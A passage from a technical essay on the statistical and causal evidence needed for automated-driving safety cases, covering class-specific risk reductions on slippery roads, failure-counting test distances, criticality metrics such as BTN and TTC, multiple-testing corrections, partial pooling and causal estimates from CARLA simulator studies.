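The Insurance Institute's figure for Waymo from 2021 to 2024 is 68% fewer crashes per mile, which gives an R of 0.32. In the part of Jang's data that covers the same years and consists almost entirely of Waymo's cars, crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a share of all crashes that was 0.09 to 0.32 times the share for human drivers. Multiplying that range by R gives 90 to 97% fewer crashes of this type per mile. The estimate is rough because Jang used a national sample of human crashes and the Insurance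 Institute used local ones. It also requires sorting the crashes by type, so it doesn't rely on the average alone.

**The effect is the same in every class.** If a rule lowers the BTN by the same percentage in every class, the overall percentage applies to slippery roads too. A developer may be able to use physics to argue that this holds. The BTN is inversely proportional to the gap, so increasing the gap from 3 to 5 metres cuts it by 40% on any surface at the same speeds.

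This argument covers only one situation, not the whole class. The overall effect of the 5-metre rule on snow also depends on how often cars come within 5 metres of each other there. If drivers leave larger gaps on snow, the rule will rarely make a difference.

Without such a mechanism, the developer has to show from data that the effect is uniform. Medical researchers often start by assuming that it roughly is. *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects* distinguishes effects that vary in size from effects that vary in direction, and says the second kind may be uncommon. Before analysing CRASH-2, the researchers decided to use the overall relative risk as the best guide for every subgroup unless a test for differences gave a p-value below 0.001. Time to treatment met this threshold, but blood pressure and type of injury did not.

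A safety case could adopt a similar rule, written down before the developer sees the results. But a test that finds no difference does not prove that there is none. Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010) warn in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* that the usual subgroup analyses often miss even large variations in benefit and harm.

*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) used Swedish data to compare cars with and without automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians. It had no mileage figures, so it used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of how much each group drove. The estimated reduction in crashes with pedestrians was 20.3% in daylight and 16.9% in darkness, both close to the overall 19.9%. The margin of error for darkness is 17.9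 points, however, so the data are also compatible with no effect in darkness, which is what the American study found on unlit roads. By location, the estimated reductions were 34% at intersections and 11% on straight roads, so the average of about 20% does not describe the effect in either place.

If separate measurements show an improvement in each class, the developer can cite the average as a fair summary. The average adds nothing to the claim about slippery roads, which the measurement on those roads already supports.

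Paired simulations can show whether a rule made any individual drive more dangerous, which is more useful than an average. If it made none of the simulated drives more dangerous, it cannot have raised the mean risk of any group of those drives, including classes that nobody has thought of. This supports a claim that the rule does no harm within the simulated conditions. A claim that the rule reduces risk in a particular class needs more evidence, because the rule could, for example, have no effect (D_i = 0) in every drive on snow.

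In the invented test of the 5-metre rule, the mean highest BTN fell by 6.5%. The developer could infer from this alone that slippery roads became safer only if it knew that slippery roads accounted for more than 93.5% of the original total. Slippery roads don't account for nearly that much in any ordinary city, so Koopmann and colleagues are right about their own example.

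## Whether reductions can be measured class by class

If a developer cannot infer from the average risk reduction that slippery roads became safer, they have to measure on slippery roads. Measuring every class of danger this way can be impractical, because there are many classes and most are rare. This is a serious problem if the developer has to count failures, which can take billions of kilometres of driving. It is a much smaller problem if they estimate the mean of a criticality metric, for which a few hundred drives may be enough.

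### Counting failures

Suppose a car fails with probability p each time it meets a certain danger, independently of the other times. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After n clean encounters, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer needs three million encounters with a danger without a failure to show that a car fails at most once per million such encounters. If the car meets that danger once every 1,000 km, it needs to drive 3 billion km, which is more than the 2.1 billion km needed to compare deaths under automated and human driving.

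*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) shows that ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning to set test distances. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, but its example uses 67%. That level would require 1.1 million clean encounters, and 99% confidence would require 4.6 million.

Cars that are safer than required often fail such a test. A car with a third of the permitted failure rate has only a 37% chance of completing three million encounters without a failure, and even a car with a tenth of the permitted rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. After a failure, the developer cannot simply extend the test, because each extension gives an unsafe car another chance to pass. A test that allows for one failure from the start needs 4.7 million encounters.

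The same test kilometres can count towards several classes, so the total distance needed is the distance for the rarest class. The developer can reduce that distance by testing on roads where the danger is more common. If the car meets ice every 10 km, three million encounters take 30 million km instead of 3 billion, although the ice on those roads may differ from the ice in the ODD.

### Detecting a change in a mean

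Every drive adds information about the mean of a metric, whether or not anything goes wrong. To compare drives with and without a rule, the developer needs about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

drives in each group. Here σ is the standard deviation of the metric and δ the change to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size if it exists. If the brake threat number (BTN) has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the rule lowers its mean by 0.1, the formula gives 142 drives per group. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from one per million encounters to one per two million would take about 47 million encounters per group.

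Even fewer drives are needed if a simulator runs the same drive with and without the rule. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two results, 29 pairs are enough. Halving the effect δ quadruples the number of drives needed.

At 284 drives per class, testing the 116 factors in the German accident data would take about 33,000 drives, and testing all 6,670 pairs of factors would take about 1.9 million. Only a simulator could run that many, but a test track could cover a few important classes. Class-specific evidence is therefore feasible to collect, if a lower BTN in a class means less harm there.

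### How well a metric tracks harm

To check a metric's validity, analysts usually choose a threshold, treat every situation beyond it as critical and compare the result with a set of situations that someone has already classified. Westhofen and colleagues describe the agreement with two figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of critical situations that the metric identifies as critical.
- Specificity is the share of uncritical situations that it identifies as uncritical.

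A looser threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. One way to choose the threshold is to maximise Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Neurohr and colleagues give an example for time to collision (TTC), using variations of a single traffic scenario and human judgements of which were critical. At the best threshold, the metric missed 29% of the critical cases (sensitivity 0.71) and raised a false alarm in 6% of the others (specificity 0.94). That threshold was 0.24, presumably in seconds, far below the one to three seconds analysts commonly use.

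Errors of this size distort a measured reduction. Suppose 10% of drives are critical and a rule halves that share. The share that the metric classifies as critical then falls from 12.5% to 9.25%, or by about a quarter instead of a half. If only one drive in a thousand is critical to begin with and the rule still halves that share, the measured fall is about 0.5%, because most of the drives the metric classifies as critical are false alarms.

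Human judgements are also an imperfect standard, because a situation can feel dangerous without being likely to end in a crash. Neurohr and colleagues suggest asking many people instead of one expert. That would make the labels more representative, but they would still be opinions.

### Metrics that work in one class and fail in another

Time-to-collision (TTC) suits a car following another. At a junction, it can miss a crash if the prediction treats each vehicle as a point. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 m/s. Their centres are 20 and 22 metres from the point where their paths cross, so they reach it after 2.0 and 2.2 seconds. The centres are never in the same place at the same time, so the TTC is infinite even though the cars collide.

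A newer form of TTC predicts the area each vehicle will cover and finds when those areas first overlap. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), this extends the metric to crossing, turning and changing lanes. Neurohr and colleagues instead developed predictive encroachment time, the gap between two road users' predicted arrival times at the same point. It is 0.2 seconds in the example, which correctly indicates danger. However, it is zero for two cars that are both 20 seconds from the junction and have plenty of time to adjust, so Neurohr and colleagues also created versions that give less weight to distant encounters.

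TTC ignores friction, so even a version with better geometry would show no benefit from a new winter tyre, however much the tyre shortened braking distance. BTN accounts for friction, but only if the car or simulator has the right value for the available grip.

Recent tests against real crashes show how much performance can change between data sets. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 100-Car and SHRP2, two American studies of ordinary drivers. They calculated the average specificity over the range where thresholds caught at least 90% of the dangerous events. A random score would average 5%.

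| Metric | What it measures | 100-Car | SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | Time until the vehicles' areas overlap | 80.1% | 52.0% |
| Time Advantage | Time between two road users passing the same point | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Emergency Index | Braking or steering needed to avoid a conflict | 83.9% | 45.0% |
| Generalised surrogate safety measure | How unusually small a gap is for its context | 82.8% | 76.5% |
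| New learned score | Ranking learned from pairs of more and less dangerous moments | 97.1% | 85.9% |

The three metrics based on simple physics lost much of their advantage in SHRP2. The SHRP2 events were all crashes, while the 100-Car events included near misses, which may partly explain the difference. BTN was not tested, but the Emergency Index is closely related to it, and the Emergency Index's result is a reason not to assume that BTN works equally well everywhere.

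The generalised measure performed better. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, trained it on ordinary driving without crash data. In tests on 2,591 crashes and near-crashes, it gave a median warning of 2.6 seconds and did better than older metrics in rear-end, merging and turning conflicts. Its weakness is that rarity is an unreliable sign of danger, since, as Li and colleagues point out, a rare situation may be safe and a common one hazardous.

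The link between hard braking and crashes also varies by place. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the link was much stronger in Virginia. If the logarithm in the paper's model is natural, a segment with half as much hard braking as another had about 15% fewer crashes in Virginia and about 1% fewer in California. These are associations between roads, so they do not show what would happen if a design rule reduced hard braking on a given road.

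*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that such metrics reliably rank situations by severity but do not reliably estimate absolute risk. A developer who halves the mean BTN on slippery roads can therefore argue that driving there has become less dangerous, if the metric ranks slippery situations correctly, but cannot claim that injuries have halved.

The figure of 142 drives does not include the data needed to check the metric in each class. To estimate a sensitivity of 0.71 to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 317 situations from that class that are known to be critical. That many have been recorded for common conflicts, but hardly anyone has as many recorded near misses on black ice.

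### Splitting the risk by triggering condition

A developer can also break the path to an injury into steps and measure each one. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, propose a formula for this within the framework of ISO 21448. A triggering condition T leads to hazardous behaviour B, which leads to a hazardous event E and then to harm H:

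P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) P(B | T) P(E | B, T) P(H | E, B, T)

The sum covers every known combination of T, B and E. It gives an upper limit because it counts harm twice when two combinations occur together.

Their example is a truck with sheets of ice on its load. The car may fail to notice the ice and follow too closely. Or it may see the ice fall, start to swerve, and abandon the manoeuvre because another vehicle is in the next lane. In both cases the ice can hit the car and injure someone inside. With invented frequencies, the calculation looks like this:

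| Step | Ice not noticed | Failed swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Ice on the truck ahead, once per 10,000 km | Ice falls in front of the car, once per 10 million km |
| Hazardous behaviour | Car follows too closely, 1 in 100 | Car swerves towards an occupied lane, 1 in 10 |
| Hazardous event | Ice falls while the car is too close, 1 in 1,000 | Car abandons the swerve with ice in its path, 1 in 5 |
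| Harm | Injury, 1 in 10 | Injury, 1 in 10 |
| Result | 1 injury per 10 billion km | 2 injuries per 10 billion km |

The developer would have to drive 10 billion km without an injury to confirm the combined limit of 3 injuries per 10 billion km directly. Showing that the car follows too closely in at most 1% of encounters takes only 300 encounters in which it never follows too closely, or 3 million km of driving.

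The saving depends on knowing the other numbers. The worked example in ISO 21448 takes several of them from field data and considers only one kind of hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues object to both simplifications. In the table, leaving out the failed swerve would omit two thirds of the risk. Almost any of the probabilities can also depend on the system. For example, a car whose routing favours motorways spends more time behind trucks. The developer therefore needs to validate each figure or justify taking it from another source.

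According to Betschinske and colleagues, error probabilities also add up when a developer combines two estimates. For 95% confidence in all eight probabilities and frequencies in the table together, each would need 99.4%, which raises the number of clean encounters required from 300 to 508. That increase is modest. The larger problem is that the formula covers only known combinations, so it leaves out any that involve triggering conditions missing from the list.

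### Ways to reduce the test effort

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road testing, including this kind of decomposition. They found significant shortcomings in all ten and concluded that none could completely replace road tests.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMW's engineers quantify uncertainty separately for each hazard scenario, so class-specific evidence is at least feasible in a narrow operational design domain.

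In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The engineers estimate their failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which avoids assuming that a sensor with no failures is perfect. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

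The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but a class of danger often makes them fail together. If heavy snow blinds all three sensors in one encounter out of 5,000, the true failure probability is at least 2 × 10⁻⁴, about 18 times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have an 82% chance of containing no such case. The developer could discover the problem much sooner by testing in heavy snow.

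Bayesian statistics lets developers include what they know from earlier vehicles. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how likely they consider each failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. The choice of prior can substantially reduce the testing required. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that favours very low rates, lowers the required number of clean encounters from three million to 1.9 million without any new evidence. Until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge, Betschinske and colleagues recommend a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. They also warn that a small software change can make experience with a previous version unrepresentative.

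Another method fits a statistical distribution to the most extreme values of a criticality metric and extrapolates to collisions. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies in which this method gave results consistent with accident statistics and needed much less driving than counting collisions would. But the estimates depended heavily on the metric, so a developer who extrapolates from a metric that fails to detect danger in one class will underestimate the collisions in that class.

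### The cost of finer classes

Testing more classes produces more false results. If a rule has no effect in any of 20 classes and the developer tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will falsely show an effect. About half of these false effects will look like improvements. A developer who reports only the classes that appear to improve could therefore make a rule that does nothing seem to reduce risk.

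One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 classes, the level becomes 0.25% and the number of drives needed per group rises from 142 to 269, an increase that most simulation budgets can cover. However, the correction also makes real harm in a class harder to detect, so the developer should not apply it when looking for classes that a rule has made worse.

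Whether a correction for multiple testing is needed depends on the claim. If the safety case claims an improvement in every one of the 20 classes, a 5% test in each is strict enough, because any class without an improvement has at most a 5% chance of passing. But with 142 drives per group and 80% power in each class, a rule that improves every class has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20 tests. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 325 drives per group.

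The choice of boundaries between classes can also introduce error. A developer who tries friction limits of 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45 and reports only the best result has run four tests, although the report shows only one. Fixing the limit in advance prevents this, but the limit is still arbitrary. It is often better to plot a rule's effect against friction, without a limit.

Drawing such a curve means assuming that the car behaves similarly at similar friction values. Betschinske and colleagues note that tests at selected points rely on the same assumption and that it does not always hold. A car that switches to a winter mode at a friction value of 0.35 may behave quite differently just above and just below that value. A finer grid of tests would be more likely to reveal the jump but would require more tests.

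### Borrowing data from other classes

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating every class separately and using one average for all. The estimate for each class moves towards the overall average, and it moves furthest where there are few data. In a simple version, if y_k is the measured reduction in class k and ȳ the average reduction, the pooled estimate is

w_k y_k + (1 − w_k) ȳ, with w_k = τ² / (τ² + s² / n_k)

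Here n_k is the number of paired drives in the class, s is the standard deviation of the differences within it, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between classes. The estimate for a class stays close to the average when τ is small and depends mostly on the class's own data when τ is large.

This reduces the errors caused by both small samples and multiple comparisons, because a surprising result from a few drives gets less weight. It assumes that, before seeing the results, the developer has no reason to expect a larger effect in one class than in another. It also assumes that the true effects follow a known type of distribution, usually a bell curve, and that there are enough classes to estimate τ.

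Those assumptions are hard to defend for a rule that may work on most roads and fail on ice. Suppose a rule lowers the BTN by 0.10 on average, with τ = 0.05 and s = 0.2, but raises it by 0.05 in 20 pairs of drives on black ice. The weight w_k is then 0.56, and the pooled estimate for black ice is a reduction of 0.017. The measured increase in danger now appears as a benefit because the estimate borrows from the other classes. The 95% interval runs from an increase of 0.05 to a reduction of 0.08, so a developer who reported it would at least show that the direction of the effect is uncertain.

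With 500 pairs on black ice and the same measured result, the pooled estimate is an increase of 0.045, and the other classes hardly affect it. The developer could also pool black ice only with packed snow and other slippery surfaces, where the physics is similar. For a class with no data, the formula returns the average, so the developer is again assuming what the measurements were supposed to show.

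## What causal estimates have shown so far

Measurements on slippery roads do not show how much of the danger comes from the slipperiness itself. Researchers have begun to apply causal methods to such questions in automated driving, mostly with simulated or invented data.

### Parked cars, darkness and rain in a simulator

In his 2023 slides, Neurohr reports an experiment in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator. An automated car drives straight across a three-armed city junction while a cyclist turns left and ignores the car's right of way. Up to seven parked cars may block the view. Neurohr ran the scene 900 times and drew the conditions at random, including the weather, the parked cars, and target speeds of 25 to 60 km/h for the car and 10 to 25 km/h for the cyclist. The car detected the cyclist with a front camera. The outcome was required braking:

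| Comparison | Difference in mean required braking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view against clear view | 2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Low against high illumination | 0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| Low against medium illumination | 0.41 m/s² | 1.14 |
| Medium against high illumination | 0.44 m/s² | 1.13 |
| High against low precipitation | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

An obstructed view had by far the largest effect. The difference and the ratio together imply that it raised the mean from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². On the dry asphalt of the earlier examples, this would raise the brake threat number (BTN) from 0.31 to 0.57.

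The figures for illumination are inconsistent. If the car has to brake harder in the dark, the mean should be higher in medium light than in bright light. But dividing each difference by its ratio minus one gives a mean of about 2.9 m/s² for medium light and 3.4 m/s² for bright light. Rounding cannot explain this, so one of the figures or labels is probably wrong. The slides describe the implementation as preliminary and give no confidence intervals. If the standard deviation was 3 m/s² and each light level had 300 runs, the margin of error for a difference between two levels would be 0.48 m/s², which is larger than either of the two smaller differences.

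The experiment was also an easy test for causal methods. Because Neurohr drew the conditions at random, parked cars should have been about equally common in all weather conditions, so comparing runs with and without them would give nearly the same answer with or without adjustment. The result applies to an artificial mix of traffic, in which every cyclist ignores the right of way and the car's target speed is as likely to be 60 km/h as 30 km/h.

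### What an effect of zero means

Neurohr attributes the result for rain to the simulator, CARLA, which did not implement an effect of precipitation. The estimate of roughly zero was therefore correct for CARLA but is not evidence about wet streets. An engineer who applied it to real roads would stop at step 7 of the procedure, because the effect of rain would seem too small to matter, and would never look for a safety principle against it.

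The metric could also hide an effect. Required braking does not include the available grip, so a slippery road changes it only indirectly, for example when the car slows down too gradually and gets closer to the cyclist, whereas it would change BTN directly. An effect can also be zero because two influences cancel out, as when rain lengthens the braking distance but makes the car drive more slowly.

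Before accepting an estimated effect of zero, an engineer can test the set-up on a change known to matter. Here, the engineer can manually lower the tyres' grip and check that both the stopping distance and the metric increase. If either stays the same, the experiment cannot detect the effect of slippery roads, however many runs it includes.

### A brightness correction that backfires

Gansch and colleagues show how a causal estimate can change a design. In their example, engineers are considering software that adjusts image brightness for a camera system that sometimes misses objects. The probabilities are invented. The weather is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%, and it affects both the light and how hard objects are to detect.

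| Light | Misses observed at this level | Misses if the light were always at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

In the recordings, bright images look best, but 83% of them come from sunny weather. Snow accounts for 40% of the dark images. The last column removes this confounding by giving each level of light the same mix of weather, and medium light then does best. (The slides print 4.76% for low light in that column. This appears to be a slip, since the paper's probabilities give 5.75%.)

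An engineer who followed the correlation would brighten the images, and misses would rise from 5.50% to 5.66%. The design that follows from the causal analysis moves 40% of bright images and 10% of dark ones to medium brightness, and misses fall to 5.39%. The paper's probabilities also allow a calculation for each kind of weather:

| Weather | No correction | Brighter images | More images at medium brightness |
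|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 3.80% | 3.90% | 3.69% |
| Rain | 7.30% | 7.59% | 7.21% |
| Snow | 10.35% | 10.46% | 10.17% |
| All | 5.50% | 5.66% | 5.39% |

The column for brighter images assumes that the software brightens half of the medium images, which reproduces the published total of 5.66%.

With these invented numbers, medium light is best in all three kinds of weather, so the causal design helps in each. A developer could therefore cite it for snow as well as for the average. With other numbers, misses could again fall on average but rise in snow.

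The example shows that the calculation is correct when the probabilities and the graph are right. Detecting a fall from 5.50% to 5.39% in real images, at the usual 80% power, would take about 640,000 objects with the correction and as many without. The example also treats brightening an image as equivalent to adding light to the scene. Software cannot restore details that the camera never recorded, so a real correction might have a smaller effect than the calculation predicts.

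### Two ways to rank dangers

The main example in Gansch and colleagues' paper also uses invented probabilities. It has two sensors and a step that fuses their outputs. One sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the other with dense traffic and distant objects. Dense traffic also hides more objects. The paper ranks these conditions by two measures. The relative causal effect (RCE) measures how much a condition raises the rate of missed objects when it is present. The interventional risk reduction worth (IRRW) is the overall miss rate divided by what that rate would be if the condition never occurred.

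The two can disagree:

| Condition | Share of situations | RCE | IRRW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object largely hidden | 10% | 2.41 | 1.20 |
| Object partly hidden | 45% | 1.43 | 1.26 |

A largely hidden object is more dangerous to anyone who encounters it than a partly hidden one, but eliminating partly hidden objects would prevent more misses because they are so common. An engineer who wants to lower average risk should therefore start with partly hidden objects. The RCE is the relevant figure for a safety case that makes a claim about largely hidden objects.

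The ranking also depends on what each condition is compared with, so a safety case that cites an RCE has to state the comparison. When Gansch and colleagues compare largely hidden objects with fully visible ones, the RCE is 3.95, higher than the 2.66 for small objects compared with normal ones. When they compare each condition with all other situations, small objects have the higher RCE, at 3.50 against 2.41 for largely hidden objects.

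Making every object fully visible would reduce misses by 49% according to the causal calculation, compared with 60% according to ordinary conditional probabilities. The conditional estimate is too high because hidden objects are also more likely to be small and in dense traffic, and making them visible would change neither their size nor the traffic.

Gansch and colleagues also calculate the effect of two conditions together. The largest increase in misses is by a factor of 32.1, for largely hidden objects in dense traffic compared with fully visible objects in light traffic. The fusion step rarely misses an object unless both sensors do, and each of these conditions impairs a different sensor. Hidden objects alone multiply misses by 3.95 and dense traffic alone by 8.13, so the combined effect equals the product of the separate effects.

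The paper reports ratios only, but its probability tables also give the miss rates behind them:

| Pair of conditions | Misses per million objects | Misses in the reference case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely hidden object, dense traffic | 757 | 24 | 32.1 |
| Small object, dense traffic | 892 | 34 | 26.4 |
| Distant object, dense traffic | 997 | 43 | 23.0 |

Ranking the pairs by number of misses reverses their ranking by ratio, because each pair has its own reference case. The last pair also contradicts the paper's remark that two conditions affecting the same sensor rank relatively low. In dense traffic, distance raises the miss rate from 126 to 997 per million, but a developer who tested it only in light traffic would conclude that it was harmless, because there the rate falls slightly, from 43 to 33 per million.

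The method can also trace an effect through the system. About 82% of the effect of dense traffic passes through the sensor that dense traffic directly impairs, and only 2% through hidden objects. The rest appears only when both paths act together. Improving that sensor would therefore help more than working on hidden objects.

### Interacting and hidden variables

Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, ran four existing driving agents from two research systems in the CARLA simulator. Two were machine-learning models that drove from sensor data, and two had direct access to the simulator's information about the road and other traffic. The team did not design the scenarios for its own tests, so the data resemble logs that a developer might already have.

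One test concerned the scoring rule of a public CARLA competition. The rule multiplies the share of the route completed by the share driven within the lane and by a penalty factor, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, so completion and lane-keeping interact. A regression that included this interaction recovered every penalty it could estimate. Without the interaction, the estimate for hitting a vehicle was 0.48 instead of 0.6 for one agent, and the test falsely indicated a fault. Safety principles can interact in the same way. For example, slowing down may help more on ice than on dry roads.

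The researchers also tested whether agents drive worse in a different car, which is closer to a safety question. For the two learned agents, they replaced the Lincoln used in training with a small BMW Isetta. Each agent's average penalty factor fell by about 0.11 (the intervals run from roughly 0.09 to 0.13). Each run ended at the first offence, and a single offence lowers the factor by 0.3 to 0.5. If the mix of offences stayed the same, a fall of 0.11 means an additional 22 to 37% of runs ended in an offence. The estimates hardly changed when the team used only half the data, in which the two cars shared no routes.

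One of the other agents appeared to drive slightly better in the BMW. The researchers found that some scenarios placed the car in a position that already counted as an offence, such as just in front of a red light, and the BMW avoided this more often because it was shorter. The change of car caused the better score in the simulator, but the result has no bearing on road safety.

The remaining test had hidden confounders. The team wanted to know how many seconds of computing each simulated second took in two versions of CARLA. Heavy traffic affects both quantities, but the logs did not record the number of vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers therefore used the length of the route as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause of interest and shares no hidden cause with it. If all effects are linear, the calculation is

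effect of simulated time on computing time = (effect of route length on computing time) / (effect of route length on simulated time)

To check the answer, they obtained the missing traffic counts and adjusted for them directly. Compared with this benchmark, the estimates that used the instrument had a median error of 0.31 seconds, on effects of about 4 to 9 seconds. The estimates that ignored traffic had a median error of 0.001 seconds. They needed the traffic counts to learn that the hidden variables had barely distorted the result and that the instrument added more error than it removed.

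Good instruments are hard to find on real roads. Gritting can fail as an instrument for friction, even though it changes the road's grip and not the driver. If a city grits its busiest roads first, gritted roads also have more traffic, which affects braking apart from any change in friction.

### Estimates from recordings of real traffic

Recordings of real traffic avoid the simulator's gaps but limit the analyst to what the cameras captured. *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (Li and Ortiz, 2026) describes a system that infers a causal graph from annotated dashcam recordings. It uses the PC algorithm, which removes the link between two variables if they are independent once certain others are held constant. The system reruns the algorithm on resampled data to see which arrows are stable, and estimates effects by regression. Users can ask questions in plain language, such as how rain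 would change traffic density, and a language model turns them into queries. Each answer comes with the adjustment variables and assumptions behind it.

Li and Ortiz present the system as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a source of "definitive causal claims". Traffic density is also very different from criticality. Dashcams can show rain and congestion, but they do not measure grip. Neurohr and colleagues give low friction as an obvious example of a danger that nobody can reconstruct just by looking at recorded data. A causal estimate for slippery roads needs cars that measure or at least estimate friction as they drive.

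### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

A causal estimate depends on its graph being correct, and recordings alone cannot confirm the graph. Gansch and colleagues illustrate this with light and missed objects. The correlation between them is the same whichever way the arrow points, but changing the light affects detection, while missing an object does not make the scene darker. In their weather example, an engineer who left the weather out of the graph would expect high light everywhere to cut misses to 4.76%, when the true result would be 5.85%.

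The graph can be partly checked against data, because every missing arrow implies a testable prediction. If air temperature affects BTN only through friction and speed, it should not help to predict BTN once both are known. Foster and colleagues point out that software can derive a series of such tests from a graph. A failed test shows that something is wrong with the graph or the data. Passing is weaker evidence for the graph, since several graphs can imply the same predictions, and a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies none.

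An analyst can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a hidden factor raises the mean BTN by γ, and at any given speed the share of drives with that factor is higher by δ on slippery roads than elsewhere. The factor then adds γδ to the estimated effect of low friction. In the earlier example with 10,000 drives, that effect was 0.295. If worn tyres raise the BTN by 0.2 and are 30 percentage points more common on slippery roads, they account for 0.06 and leave an effect of 0.235. To explain the whole effect, they would have to raise the BTN by almost 1, which is hard to believe. An analyst can use this check to judge whether a plausible confounder could overturn the result, but not to find out which confounders exist.

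Another check is to look for an effect where there should be none. If cars with a new rule for icy roads also have a lower BTN than cars without it in July, when the rule never applies, something other than the rule must explain the difference. The cars with the rule may have newer tyres or work in a quieter district.

### Coarse categories and missing combinations

The adjustment formula sums over separate categories, so analysts often divide continuous variables such as speed into a few levels. Koopmann and colleagues warn that the resulting errors are negligible only for rather well-behaved variables. The errors can be large. Suppose an analyst counts every speed above 50 km/h as fast, and fast drivers average 80 km/h on dry roads and 60 km/h on slippery ones. The braking needed to stop for a fixed obstacle increases with the square of speed, so the slippery drives need only 56% as much.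 If the slippery road halves the available grip, the true RCE is 2, but the analyst finds only 2 × 0.56, or about 1.13, within the fast category, despite having adjusted for speed.

The analyst can repeat the calculation with narrower categories. If the estimate keeps changing as the categories narrow, the original ones were too coarse. But narrower categories contain fewer drives, and some will be empty. In the tests by Foster and colleagues, neither of the agents with direct access to the simulator's information hit a pedestrian, so there was no penalty to estimate. One learned agent hit a pedestrian only once, which gave an estimate but no confidence interval. Drones are often used to record traffic, but Koopmann and colleagues note that these recordings may contain very little rain or strong wind.

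A regression can hide these gaps because it produces an estimate even for combinations that never occurred. In the example with two sensors, suppose the data contain no distant objects in dense traffic. A model that multiplies the separate effects would predict about 96 misses per million, but the true figure is 997. The simplest check is to count the drives in each combination before estimating. If a combination has none, the developer can collect more data, as Koopmann and colleagues suggest, or exclude those conditions from the claim.

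### From the simulator to the road

Simulation makes it easy to fill empty categories, but only with what the simulator can represent. Koopmann and colleagues say there is no widely applicable measure of a simulator's validity with an agreed passing threshold. Their own check, which compares the results from different sets of adjustment variables, would not have detected the missing rain in CARLA, because all the sets would have agreed on an effect near zero.

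The causal graph is more useful here as a list of requirements. Each arrow, such as the one from black ice to friction, must have a counterpart in the simulator's code, which an engineer can check before running any tests. To find out whether the simulated effect has the right strength, the developer has to make the same change in reality, for instance by wetting a test track and braking from the same speeds as in the simulation. The braking distance should increase by the same amount in both. Agreement on ordinary dry-road driving is not enough, because a simulator can reproduce it perfectly and still model the effect of water incorrectly.

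Randomness in the simulator also complicates comparisons of drives with and without a safety principle. The paired tests in earlier examples assume that a simulator can run the same drive twice. Foster and colleagues report that pedestrians in CARLA move randomly even with a fixed random seed. Some drives that seem more dangerous under the principle may therefore differ only by chance. A developer can measure this noise by running each drive twice without the principle.

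Simulation can also be slow. Foster and colleagues' runs took about 13 minutes each on average. At that speed, the 33,000 drives needed to test 116 factors would take one computer about ten months.

### Safety principles still await a test

By 2023, Neurohr and colleagues had developed safety principles only in theory and calculated causal effects for only a few examples. The later studies do not provide the missing evidence. The abstract of the 2025 version of the paper by Koopmann and colleagues mentions no test of a safety principle. Gansch and colleagues come closest to one by comparing the system with and without the brightness correction, but they used invented data and leave validation with real data to future work. Their slides from September 2025 list three remaining difficulties: the amount of data needed for rare events, the reliance on experts to draw the graphs, and the verification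 of the finished models.

Causal estimates have been more useful for finding faults. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* uses them to decide which vehicles in a simulated scene to change next. Its method found the first critical scenario after an average of 32 scenarios, compared with 72 for the best alternative. Errors matter less in this role because a poor estimate wastes some computing time, but any collision it leads to can still be examined. A safety case has no similar check if it overestimates how well a rule works.

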